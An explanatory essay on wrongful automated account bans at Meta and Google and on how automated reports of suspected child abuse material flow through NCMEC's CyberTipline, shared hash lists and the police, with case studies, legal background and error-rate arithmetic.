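In August 2025, the BBC reported that tens of thousands of people had been complaining for months about wrongful bans from Facebook and Instagram. More than 500 of them had contacted the BBC, according to extracts in Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* Meta had admitted in June that it wrongly removed some Facebook groups, but denied there was a wider problem. Meta often lifted bans after the BBC asked about them.

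Some of those corrections didn't last. After the BBC's questions, Meta restored one woman's accounts, including the Instagram account of her dress shop. Five minutes later it suspended her personal account again but left the shop's account up. Another user had appealed for a month before Instagram apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, the company banned him from Instagram again and, for the first time, from Facebook.

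These second bans resemble the daughter's ban in the example, but nobody outside Meta knows what caused them. The same classifier might have scanned the same harmless post again, or one database might have kept the old flag after another deleted it.

Other bans hit several accounts at once. The owner of a children's gym in California told a local broadcaster that Meta had taken down the gym's Facebook and Instagram pages as well as his personal account, TechRound reported. Hoodline's *Maryland Users Say Meta AI Wrongly Disabled Instagram Accounts* (2026), an AI-assisted rewrite of a CBS Baltimore report, describes a case in which Meta accused a teenager's Instagram account of sexually exploiting a minor. By the next morning, Meta had permanently disabled the linked Instagram and Facebook accounts of both the girl and her mother, Jenny Buschmann, with no option to appeal. The article doesn't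 explain how Meta had linked the accounts or whether Meta ever accused the mother of anything.

Cascades through families probably stay small. Suppose each banned person shares a device, a phone number or a card with three other people, and the company bans one in ten of them because of that link. The reproduction number, counted in people, is then 0.3, and a mistaken ban removes about 1.4 people on average, including the first. But each of them may lose several accounts, along with the photos, messages and customers attached to those accounts.

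Several of the people who say Meta wrongly accused them of child exploitation work with children. They include the gym owner, as well as a private tutor and a student who sometimes works at a preschool, both reported by the Baltimore television station WMAR. People in such jobs may post more pictures of children, which a classifier could mislabel. Reporters may also be more likely to cover them because the accusation is especially harmful to them.

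On 21 July 2026, the New York Times published an investigation of similar cases. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes two of them. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta accused them of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review.

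For 17 years, Athenia Rodney had run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken them over. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but Meta restored the accounts only after the Times intervened.

A hijacking makes linked bans harder to judge. If the hackers posted illegal material, Meta was right that the account contained it and wrong only about who posted it. Removing the material would still be correct. Closing the owner's other accounts would make sense if the hackers controlled those too, but only until the owner regained control.

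### Corrections and appeals

A comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) is some of the clearest evidence that Meta can correct a wrongful ban without restoring linked accounts. An American user writes that Meta suspended their Facebook account after its software wrongly flagged an old post as child sexual exploitation. Meta reversed the decision, restored the post and confirmed that there had been no violation. The user's linked Instagram account stayed disabled, and the user says that Meta never reviewed it separately or offered an appeal. Another commenter asks the Board to stop Meta from automatically disabling linked accounts without reviewing each one separately. Nobody has independently checked the users' claims.

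People who open a new account to replace a banned one can fall under the rule against evading bans. The Oversight Board accepted comments from more than 750 people, some of whom said this had happened to them, including some who had opened the new account to pay for customer support. A Toronto woman lost an Instagram account she had used for 16 years, and the same message appeared when she tried to start another. *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn't know why* (Foran, 2026) reports that a support team then told her Meta had "already acknowledged an error" with her account but that its decision was final. An error can therefore keep spreading after Meta acknowledges it, because the ban is still on record when the person opens a new account.

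Many commenters also believed software had decided their appeals, and some had received a rejection within moments. The Oversight Board called an appeal ineffective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. A checker that shares the original classifier's model and data has the same weakness.

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more of its moderation. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, the company also said that people would still lead the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. Users in the Times investigation say their appeals were rejected quickly, with no mention of a specific post.

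Human reviewers can also fail to correct a mistaken ban. In one of the BBC's cases, a human moderator apparently checked the account in June and confirmed the ban, but Instagram apologised for it at the end of July. A reviewer who sees only the flag and the post may repeat the classifier's mistake, especially if the user can't explain the context. The Board wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, which would at least give reviewers new evidence.

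### How often Meta is wrong

Meta rejects the idea that AI has made its decisions worse. According to The Next Web, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new tools catch 10% more violations than human reviewers do and make 13% fewer mistakes. He also said that Meta's older tools had issued the bans in all five cases the Times raised.

If that is right, those cases are weak evidence about the new tools. But Meta's percentages don't reveal much about the risk to an innocent user. A 13% reduction could mean going from 10 wrong decisions per hundred to 8.7, or from 1 to 0.87. Across a million bans, that would leave either 87,000 mistakes or 8,700. The word "mistakes" might also include violations the tools missed. And if cheaper software leads Meta to make twice as many decisions, total mistakes would rise by 74% even though each decision was more reliable.

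Meta's published precision figures cover removed content. They may not hold for banned accounts, and are even less likely to hold for accounts banned because of a link to another account. Neither Meta, nor the Oversight Board, nor the journalists covering these cases have published the share of account bans that are wrong.

The error rate of Meta's bans can't be worked out from the number of complaints. In the first half of 2025, Facebook deleted more than 10 million accounts in a campaign against spam, according to The Independent's *Facebook deletes millions of accounts in ‘heartbreaking’ purge*. If 1% of those deletions were mistakes, that would be more than 100,000 wrongly deleted accounts. Tens of thousands of complaints are therefore consistent with either a low or a high error rate, since many people never complain and some who do have broken the rules. Petitions against Meta's bans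 had more than 36,000 signatures in 2025 and more than 60,000 by July 2026, but people can sign without having lost an account.

Public bodies don't have much better data. The Maryland attorney general's office has closed 425 complaints about Facebook and Instagram since the start of 2025, but Hoodline notes that not all of them were about wrongful lockouts. New Zealand's online safety organisation, NetSafe, told RNZ (2025) that it had no count of complaints about mistaken Meta bans.

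Meta could measure how often its bans are wrong by having experienced reviewers examine a random sample of banned accounts, as it already does for removed content. It would need a separate sample of accounts banned because of a link to another account, since an overall average would hide their error rate. The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, which would be useful but wouldn't show how many of those decisions were wrong. Counting successful appeals would miss wrongful bans that were upheld on appeal.

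### The Google suspension of 28 November 2026

On 28 November 2026, the software developer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He lost access to Gmail, Google Photos and Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, which Ammon News republished. Millions of people saw the post. Google had already restored other users' access to Antigravity after an earlier dispute, so many developers assumed that they could lose their email by using its AI tools.

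Google gave a different reason in its notice, saying that someone appeared to have created or used the account alongside multiple others to break its policies, and that a computer program or bot might have created it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* that if Dunnagan did nothing, Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027. The notice shows that Google judged the account to be linked to others, but Google hasn't said which accounts it meant or whether it suspended them too.

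Dunnagan had created the account a few years earlier and used it as a secondary one. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that the ban came while Dunnagan was trying to verify his identity, as Antigravity had asked him to do. Google restored the account within a day. Dunnagan then explained that starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off Google's fraud detection.

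On 30 November, Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI usage. The company blamed automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or other abuse, and compared them to a bank's fraud monitoring. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also attributed the suspension to automated security signals, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

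Sudden activity after a long silence is a reasonable warning sign of hijacking, though an owner returning to an old account can look the same. When an account is hijacked, Google needs to lock the thief out until the victim proves who they are, whereas someone running a bot network should lose all of the accounts. Google's statement mentioned hijacking, but its notice treated Dunnagan more like a bot operator.

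On 1 December, Google began letting more people lift a suspension themselves by SMS verification. Users show that they control a phone number by receiving a code. This takes an ordinary user a minute, but someone running a thousand fake accounts has to find many numbers or reuse a few. It doesn't help people who have lost access to the number on file. Google also said that a temporary lock deletes nothing, but some users on X reported missing files and emails after regaining access, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026).

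### Banning someone from a service or from everything

Google says it handles misuse of its AI tools more narrowly. If someone breaks the rules of Gemini or Antigravity, its standard approach is to warn them and then disable only their access to that tool.

In February 2026, Google cut off Antigravity users who had connected it to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In *Appeal Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, one affected user quotes the error message, "this service has been disabled in this account". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that on 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using such tools. However, VentureBeat reported that some users claimed on social media to have lost their Google accounts altogether. Those claims may be mistaken, or other automated systems may have flagged the same people.

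Closing a user's whole account can do much more damage than closing one service, even when the classifiers make the same errors. Suppose one login gives access to ten services, and each service wrongly flags a different 0.1% of innocent users, so that about 1% of innocent users receive a false flag. Each of these users loses one service if the company closes only the service that raised the flag, but all ten if it closes the whole account.

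The loss is greater still when one of the services is email. People use an email address to reset passwords, receive security codes and contact other companies, so losing it can lock them out of accounts that Google doesn't run. It also makes appealing harder. A father whom Google wrongly reported to the police in 2021 also lost his whole account.

Account-wide bans have advantages when the flag concerns the person rather than one service. Someone who threatens to kill a journalist on Instagram could do the same on Facebook. A thief who has the password to a Google account can open every service behind it, so locking only Gmail would leave the victim's photos and files exposed. The case for a broad ban is much weaker when someone has used a coding tool in a forbidden way, since that is weak evidence of how they use email.

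Narrow bans can also spread if the services depend on each other. In the same week as Dunnagan's suspension, the developer Ed Andersen said that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising programme for publishers, and this led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. Sharma points out that Andersen never said he had lost his whole Google account, although other people repeated the story as if he had. The YouTube channel could lose its income without being flagged itself, because it needed a working AdSense account, which in turn needed a working payments account.

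Companies could use penalties short of a full ban. Skeadas and colleagues recommend restricting access to features such as livestreaming, advertising or earning money before banning someone permanently. The Oversight Board suggested a read-only mode, in which users keep their account but can't post for a while, and noted that Instagram currently has few penalties between a block on livestreaming and permanent removal.

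Restrictions of this kind especially suit linked accounts, because the evidence against them is usually weaker than the evidence against the account that triggered the bans. In the Maryland case, Meta could have stopped the mother from posting while it examined her account, but still let her read her messages and download her photos. If the accusation against her daughter turned out to be wrong, Meta would have had much less to restore.

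## Automated reports to the police through the CyberTipline

Google handled Dunnagan's suspension internally and could undo it in a day. Flags for child sexual abuse material go beyond the company, because US law requires companies to report what they find. In February 2021, one such flag led the San Francisco police to investigate a father over photographs he had taken of his sick son. The police cleared him, but Google never restored his account.

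### A father's photographs for the doctor

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) made the case public. Mark, who asked the newspaper to use only his first name, noticed a painful swelling in his toddler's groin on a Friday night. He took photographs with his Android phone, and a nurse asked the family to send some before a video appointment the next morning. Mark's wife sent them from her iPhone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which soon cleared the infection.

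Meanwhile, Mark's phone had backed up the photographs to Google's servers, where software scanned them. Some scanning tools compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, but that doesn't work for a new photograph. So in 2018 Google developed a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has reported before, and it flagged Mark's photographs. A Google moderator would then have looked at them to confirm that they met the federal definition of abuse material.

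Two days after taking the photographs, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account. He filled in an appeal form explaining his son's infection, and a few days later Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company, and without the number or his email he couldn't receive the security codes for many of his other accounts.

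Mark didn't know that Google had also reported him. Its reviewers had searched the rest of his account and found a video from six months earlier, of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark doesn't remember the video, but he thinks he was probably filming his wife and son one morning. Google's report went to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's system for collecting such reports, and then to the San Francisco police. Within a week of the photographs, the police had used search warrants to demand everything in his Google account, including his messages, internet searches and location history.

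The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation in December 2021, when the police sent him a letter. Mark asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent but, by Mark's account, the investigator replied that there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed to Google again and enclosed the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. In mid-2022 it told him that it was permanently deleting the account. He considered suing, but decided that it probably wasn't worth $7,000.

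Everyone who made a decision about Mark was missing something:

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | The photographs | Any reason why he took them |
| Google's moderators | The photographs, the rest of the account and, later, Mark's explanation | Probably the messages to the doctor, which his wife had sent from her own phone |
| NCMEC | Google's report | Anything that Google left out |
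| The police | The report and the contents of the account | A working way to reach Mark |
| Mark | The whole story | Any knowledge that Google had reported him |

Mark could appeal against the ban, and the police could close their case. But only Mark told Google what the police had found, and Google didn't have to act on it. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (section 2258A) sets out how a report goes from a company through NCMEC to the police. It doesn't require anybody to tell the company how the investigation ended.

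A father in Houston had almost the same experience one day after Mark. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, but Google also kept his account closed. The EFF, a digital rights group, suggests that the timing could be a coincidence or a sign of a flaw in Google's software or its human review. If there was a flaw, both cases came from the same failure. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father recovered his account, although one got some of his data back from the police.

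The mistakes could have spread further, because NCMEC adds the fingerprints of new abuse images to a list that it shares with companies. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her too. The CyberTipline also counted both boys among the more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" it reported for 2021.

### Google's defence

Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, told The New York Times that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs and also considered the video problematic. In a statement to Gizmodo for *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, the company said that its specialists consult paediatricians to recognise when a user may be seeking medical advice, and that it restores accounts when it has made an error.

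The Times reporter who saw the photographs called them explicit and thought that, without the context, the original decision to flag them was reasonable. Google may also ban people for things that aren't crimes, so being cleared by the police doesn't necessarily mean someone followed its rules.

But that argument is weak here, because Google's moderators were applying the legal definition of abuse material, and the police, who had more evidence and had examined the whole account, found that no crime had occurred. The missing rash doesn't prove much either, since Mark had noticed a swelling. The police report was new evidence, and Google should at least have explained why it didn't change the outcome.

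Google's rules have since become more flexible. Google now says that a person reviews all newly identified abuse material before the company acts on it. It also says it may send a warning or restrict some services instead of disabling the whole account. Users can appeal twice, and a reviewer reconsiders the case if they supply more information the second time. The appeals process alone wouldn't have saved Mark's account, since he also appealed twice and supplied a police report. Restricting one service instead of all of them might have helped him more.

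### What the law requires

Under section 2258A, a company must file a report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence. The duty covers child abuse imagery and, since May 2024, child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Companies may also report offences that seem planned or imminent. They don't have to scan their services, although many do.

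The law penalises silence. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised the maximum fines:

| | Before May 2024 | Now, with fewer than 100 million monthly users | Now, with 100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure to report | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Any later failure | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

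These fines apply only if the company knowingly and wilfully fails to report. Section 2258A contains no fine for reporting something innocent, and a neighbouring section protects companies from lawsuits over their reports, with exceptions such as intentional misconduct and "actual malice".

William Lawshe, a Verizon customer, tested those exceptions in court. His allegations are set out in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*, an order by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Lawshe kept legal pornography with adult models in Verizon's cloud storage. Verizon's contractor, Synchronoss, matched two of his images to fingerprints on its lists. NCMEC had labelled one "apparent" abuse material and the other "unconfirmed".

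Synchronoss reported both images automatically. In its report on the "unconfirmed" image, it stated that it had viewed the whole file and that the file showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe says that nobody had viewed it and that anybody who did would have recognised an adult. The report led to his arrest, although he later got the charges dropped. NCMEC's list had marked the image as unconfirmed, but if Lawshe is right, the police received a false claim that a person had reviewed it.

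In February 2025, the court ruled that the companies had to report the "apparent" image and that the law protected them for doing so. It let Lawshe's claims over the "unconfirmed" image go ahead. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies online abuse reporting at Stanford, objected in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025) that courts can't examine individual reports when companies file tens of millions a year. She also asked how a human review would have helped Lawshe if the police arrested him even though the images supposedly showed obvious adults. One possible answer is that the police trusted the statement that somebody had already looked.

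The parties settled in January 2026, and on 2 February the court vacated its order at their request. The ruling therefore no longer serves as a warning to companies that report material without reviewing it.

### Crying wolf

Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions, and they face fines if they fail to report money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses a model to show that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious. This dilutes the information in their reports, and the authorities can no longer tell which ones to take seriously.

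A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose a bank thinks that a transaction has a probability $q$ of being money laundering. A report costs the bank $c$, and if it fails to report real laundering, it pays a fine $F$. Reporting is the cheaper choice whenever

$$qF > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{c}{F}.$$

A higher fine therefore lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank files a report.

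Now suppose the bank has 100 transactions that are each 50% likely to be laundering, 1,000 that are each 5% likely and 10,000 that are each 0.5% likely. The authorities have time to investigate 100 reports, which they pick at random.

| Fine compared with the cost of a report | Reports filed | Reports that are correct | Cases of laundering found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 |
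| 50 times | 1,100 | 100 (9%) | 9 |
| 500 times | 11,100 | 150 (1.4%) | 1 |

With the highest fine, the reports contain three times as many real cases, but the authorities find only about one of them because all the reports look alike. If the bank sent its estimate of $q$ with each report, the authorities could start with the 100 most suspicious transactions and find 50 cases whatever the fine.

US law penalizes companies for failing to report but not for false alarms, which is the imbalance that drives this model. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) had already described the resulting incentive to over-report. A company that is unsure about an image can report it with little risk to itself and leave NCMEC and the police to assess it.

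The model fits less well in other respects. A company that honestly judges a borderline photograph to be innocent hasn't knowingly and wilfully failed to report it, so it shouldn't face a fine. A company can also reduce its legal risk by not scanning at all, which banks can't do. Companies that scan anyway presumably have other motives, such as protecting children or their own reputation, and these may also lead them to over-report.

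Total reports didn't rise after the REPORT Act increased the fines. NCMEC received nearly 36 million in 2023, a little over 20 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. But these totals aren't a good test of the model, because they also depend on which services scan and how companies group related incidents into a single report.

Evidence from Italian banks suggests that pressure to report doesn't have to make reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for failing to report only gives the bank a reason to report more. Section 2258A provides for fines but not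 for inspections of this kind.

In the model, charging for each report would also discourage weak ones, because it would raise $c$. But it would be strange to charge companies that volunteer to search for abused children. Asking them to state how sure they are of each report seems a better place to start.

### What the 2025 reports contained

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, of which about 170,000 came from the public. Just over 300 companies filed the rest, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters.

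NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for the police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little, or if it concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. Neither label indicates whether the accusation is true. A report on an innocent father can qualify as a referral because it includes his name, his address and the photographs.

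In 2025, NCMEC made more than 18.8 million referrals and classed more than 4.5 million reports as informational. Together, these total about two million more than the reports it received. NCMEC doesn't explain the difference, but section 2258A requires it to make each report available to "one or more" agencies, so it may have counted some reports more than once, for example if two countries received them.

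More than 10% of the companies' reports, or at least 2.1 million, didn't contain enough information to show where the offence happened. The law allows this because it leaves the details in a report to the company's "sole discretion". A company could meet its duty with a report that gives no name, location or file.

At the other extreme, NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports in 2025 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. These were only about one report in 400, but a delay in handling any of them could be disastrous. More than 800 online enticement reports that year described an offender who had travelled to meet a child in person. Holding every report for a day to get a second opinion would leave some of these children in danger for a day longer.

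NCMEC finds urgent reports through alerts from companies, its own internal alerts and manual review, so a useless report can take attention away from a child who needs help. In 2021, NCMEC had 40 analysts for about 80,000 reports a day, or 2,000 each. Most of those reports concerned images already in circulation, and the analysts concentrated on new ones, which might show a child nobody had identified. A photograph that a parent takes for a doctor is also new, so a mistaken report of one may get more attention than most correct reports.

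### Amazon's million false positives

About one in twenty CyberTipline reports in 2025 was a false positive from Amazon's scan of AI training data. The company had gathered billions of images and videos from the public web, and its software compared them with fingerprints of known abuse material. Amazon removed 1,098,047 items and reported them all to NCMEC. Human review found that only 4,376 of them were abuse material, a precision of 0.4%. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

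If "billions" means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most one innocent item in about 1,800, a much lower error rate than the one in a hundred assumed for the service with a million accounts. But real abuse material turned up at most once in about 457,000 items, so false positives still far outnumbered real cases.

Amazon chose what it called an "over-inclusive threshold", according to Bloomberg's investigation, carried by The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). This was sensible for cleaning training data, because losing a million innocent pictures out of billions makes almost no difference to Amazon, while training a model on abuse material could be very harmful. Amazon's mistake was to use the same threshold for reports to an organisation that works with the police.

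Amazon did better with its own customers. Human reviewers check each fingerprint match from its photo storage service, which reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

Amazon's reports on training data named no suspects and gave no locations. NCMEC told Senator Chuck Grassley that "zero" of them were actionable, The Washington Times (2026) reported. But the reports also couldn't lead the police to an innocent person, and they were easy to retract because nobody had lost an account or become a suspect. The newspaper also described other companies that had flooded investigators with innocuous images of children or adults.

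### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Before Amazon retracted these reports, many people had taken them as evidence of AI-generated abuse material. The CyberTipline's reporting form has a "Generative AI" checkbox. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the checkbox marks content believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for other things, such as real abuse images in training data or a user's written request for abuse material.

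In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in the whole of 2024. Its headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence of an alarming rise in AI-generated material.

Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, and in January 2026 it told Bloomberg that none of them involved AI-generated images. At least 78% of the reports behind the headline were therefore unrelated to the problem it described. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options.

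Even that letter was based on the mistaken assumption that all 380,000 reports were matches with known images of real victims. An update the next day noted that Amazon had admitted its threshold produced many false positives. Within a few months, the same reports had been described as a wave of AI-generated abuse, then as known abuse images in training data, and then as almost entirely innocent pictures.

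NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form, but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to provide. Amazon hadn't included the files or even their fingerprints. Pfefferkorn blames both sides and asks why NCMEC didn't get an explanation when reports from Amazon's AI division rose from 84 a day to more than 2,000. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so it should have been easy to ask.

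For the whole of 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI, including Amazon's 1.1 million. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the others:

| What the report concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| A user using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| A user trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
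| Abuse material that a company found in training data | 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

Even excluding Amazon's reports, about 40% of these reports don't show what AI had to do with the offence. The problem is still real, despite the misleading headline, and companies also miss AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, they labelled just over 11,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

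### Reports that nobody has looked at

The police may need a warrant to open a reported file that no employee of the company has viewed. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies. If someone at Google has already looked at a photograph, the police can generally look at it without a warrant, because they are only repeating Google's search. If only software has examined the photograph, opening it may count as a new search.

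Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that a detective could open files without a warrant because a digital fingerprint match had made it almost certain what they contained. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the appeals court that covers California ruled against the government because an agent without a warrant had opened email attachments that no Google employee had viewed.

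Where the police need a warrant to open the file, they must first persuade a judge. This can stop an error from spreading further, but the judge may have little evidence besides the report itself. Getting a warrant also takes time, which matters if a child is in danger. In Mark's case, the search warrants exposed his private life to the police but also gave them the evidence that cleared him.

Companies could avoid the problem by having an employee view every file before reporting it. This would also catch some false positives, but employees would have to look at abuse material all day. Pfefferkorn notes that moderators have sued companies over the trauma, and that smaller platforms couldn't afford enough of them. A cheaper improvement would be for every report to state truthfully whether a person had viewed the file, so that the police would know when they had only an automated match.

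### Error rates in Europe

Published error rates for reports to the police are rare. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to authorities in the European Union because their files matched known abuse material. According to the EFF, LinkedIn's manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 of these cases, or 41%. That is worrying because fingerprint matching should make fewer mistakes than a classifier that judges new images. But 75 accounts at one company are too few to draw many conclusions about other companies.

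The German figures mentioned earlier, in which federal police found about half of NCMEC's reports relevant under German criminal law, measure something different. So does a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, which found that 75% had shared images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. The EFF cites the study as evidence that scanning is inaccurate, but the software may have correctly identified an abuse image even if the report was misleading about the person who shared it.

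Supporters of scanning have quoted much better numbers. In 2022, the EU commissioner Ylva Johansson wrote that software for detecting grooming, in which an adult befriends a child to abuse them, would be 88% accurate before human review. If this means precision, 12 in every 100 flagged conversations would be innocent. But it could also mean that the software classifies 88% of each kind of conversation correctly. If 100 of a million conversations involved grooming, it would flag 88 of those 100 and about 120,000 innocent ones. A police force would need to know which she meant before agreeing to receive the reports.

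### Reports from AI companies about their users

AI companies now report requests for child abuse material as well as uploads of it. OpenAI, which reports both, filed 75,027 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). More users, new ways to upload images and stricter detection could all have contributed to the increase, and the count doesn't show how many reports were correct.

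Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported suspected abuse material to NCMEC. Meta said it would report any that it found, while Anthropic said it also scans but had not reported any from this source. Google and Meta said they keep reports from their AI work distinguishable from their other reports, which would prevent the confusion that Amazon's reports caused.

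Some AI companies still send reports that the police can hardly use. NCMEC lists Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI among the companies whose 2025 reports lacked a usable location more than half the time. It says X.AI and Amazon's AI division improved significantly in early 2026.

A written request can be harder to judge than a known image. Someone who describes child abuse to a chatbot might be planning an offence, but might also be a survivor asking for help or a novelist working on a scene. The company has no fingerprint to compare the text with, so it has to rely on a classifier, a moderator or both. But a conversation often contains the context that Mark's photographs lacked. Section 2258A lets a company include the complete communication in its report, so an officer could read what the user said before and after the flagged message.

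## Lists and labels shared between companies

A CyberTipline report goes through NCMEC to the police, but technology companies also warn each other directly. They keep shared lists of abuse images, web addresses and suspects' accounts, and each company checks its own service against them. This helps a company find offenders it would otherwise miss, but it can also spread one company's mistake to dozens of others.

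### Fingerprints, addresses and names

When a company finds an abuse image, it shares a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, instead of the image itself. Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*, a page from an online guide to child-protection technology, lists MD5 and SHA1, which match only identical files, and PhotoDNA, which can recognise altered copies.

A program calculates an exact hash from all the data in a file. Identical copies have the same hash, and different files practically never share one by accident. But saving a picture at a slightly lower quality changes its data and produces a completely different hash, so an offender can avoid a match without visibly changing the picture.

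Similarity-based hashes describe roughly what a picture looks like. Microsoft co-developed PhotoDNA, and Meta developed a similar tool called PDQ, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. A very crude version would divide a picture into 16 squares and write 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. An altered copy might differ from the original in one or two digits, so a company sets a maximum number of differing digits and treats two pictures as the same if they don't exceed it.

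This limit works like a classifier's threshold. There are 65,536 possible codes of 16 digits. With a limit of two,

$$1 + 16 + 120 = 137$$

of them match any given picture, which is about 0.2%. With a limit of four, 2,517 codes match, or about 3.8%. Real hashes are much longer, which makes accidental matches far rarer, but photographs aren't random and two innocent family pictures can have a similar layout. A loose threshold of this kind produced many false positives in Amazon's scan of its AI training data.

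A match can be wrong because the listed picture is innocent, like a photograph that a parent took for a doctor. Every company that finds a copy then gets a perfect match, so a stricter limit on how closely pictures must match doesn't help. This is contagion, because the other companies might never have flagged the picture if nobody had listed it.

The listed picture may instead show real abuse, while the software wrongly matches a different picture to it. Companies that use the same hashes and the same matching limit will all make this mistake, which is closer to a common failure. Deleting the entry would prevent the false match but would also let the real abuse image through.

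Web addresses and account details have other weaknesses. A hacked website's address may stay on a list after the owner removes the illegal material. A username may belong to different people on different services. An email address is more specific, but a hacker may have been using it.

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. Its members share hashes, web addresses, keywords and account details, which they call signals.

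A company that finds child exploitation on its service first deals with it there, and reports it to the authorities if it is illegal. It can then upload signals to Lantern. Other members choose the signals relevant to them, search their own services and review what they find.

According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, the uploader has to give each signal at least one tag for the type of abuse and state how severe the violation is and whether it has reviewed the violation. Some tags preserve context that a bare flag would lose. One marks material that people shared out of outrage, which should help a recipient tell an angry user from an offender.

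At the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 member companies, three of them financial institutions. It has since grown to 35, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals shared that year, more than three times as many as in 2024:

| Type of signal | Shared in 2024 | Shared in 2025 | Deleted in 2025 |
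|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 | 24,905 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 | 609 |
| Account details | 52,761 | 6,941 | 453 |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 | 44,210 |

Account details, the type of signal most likely to point to a particular person, made up only 0.7% of the signals shared in 2025, after their number fell by 87% in a year. The Tech Coalition wants members to share several details about each offender so that other companies are more likely to find a match.

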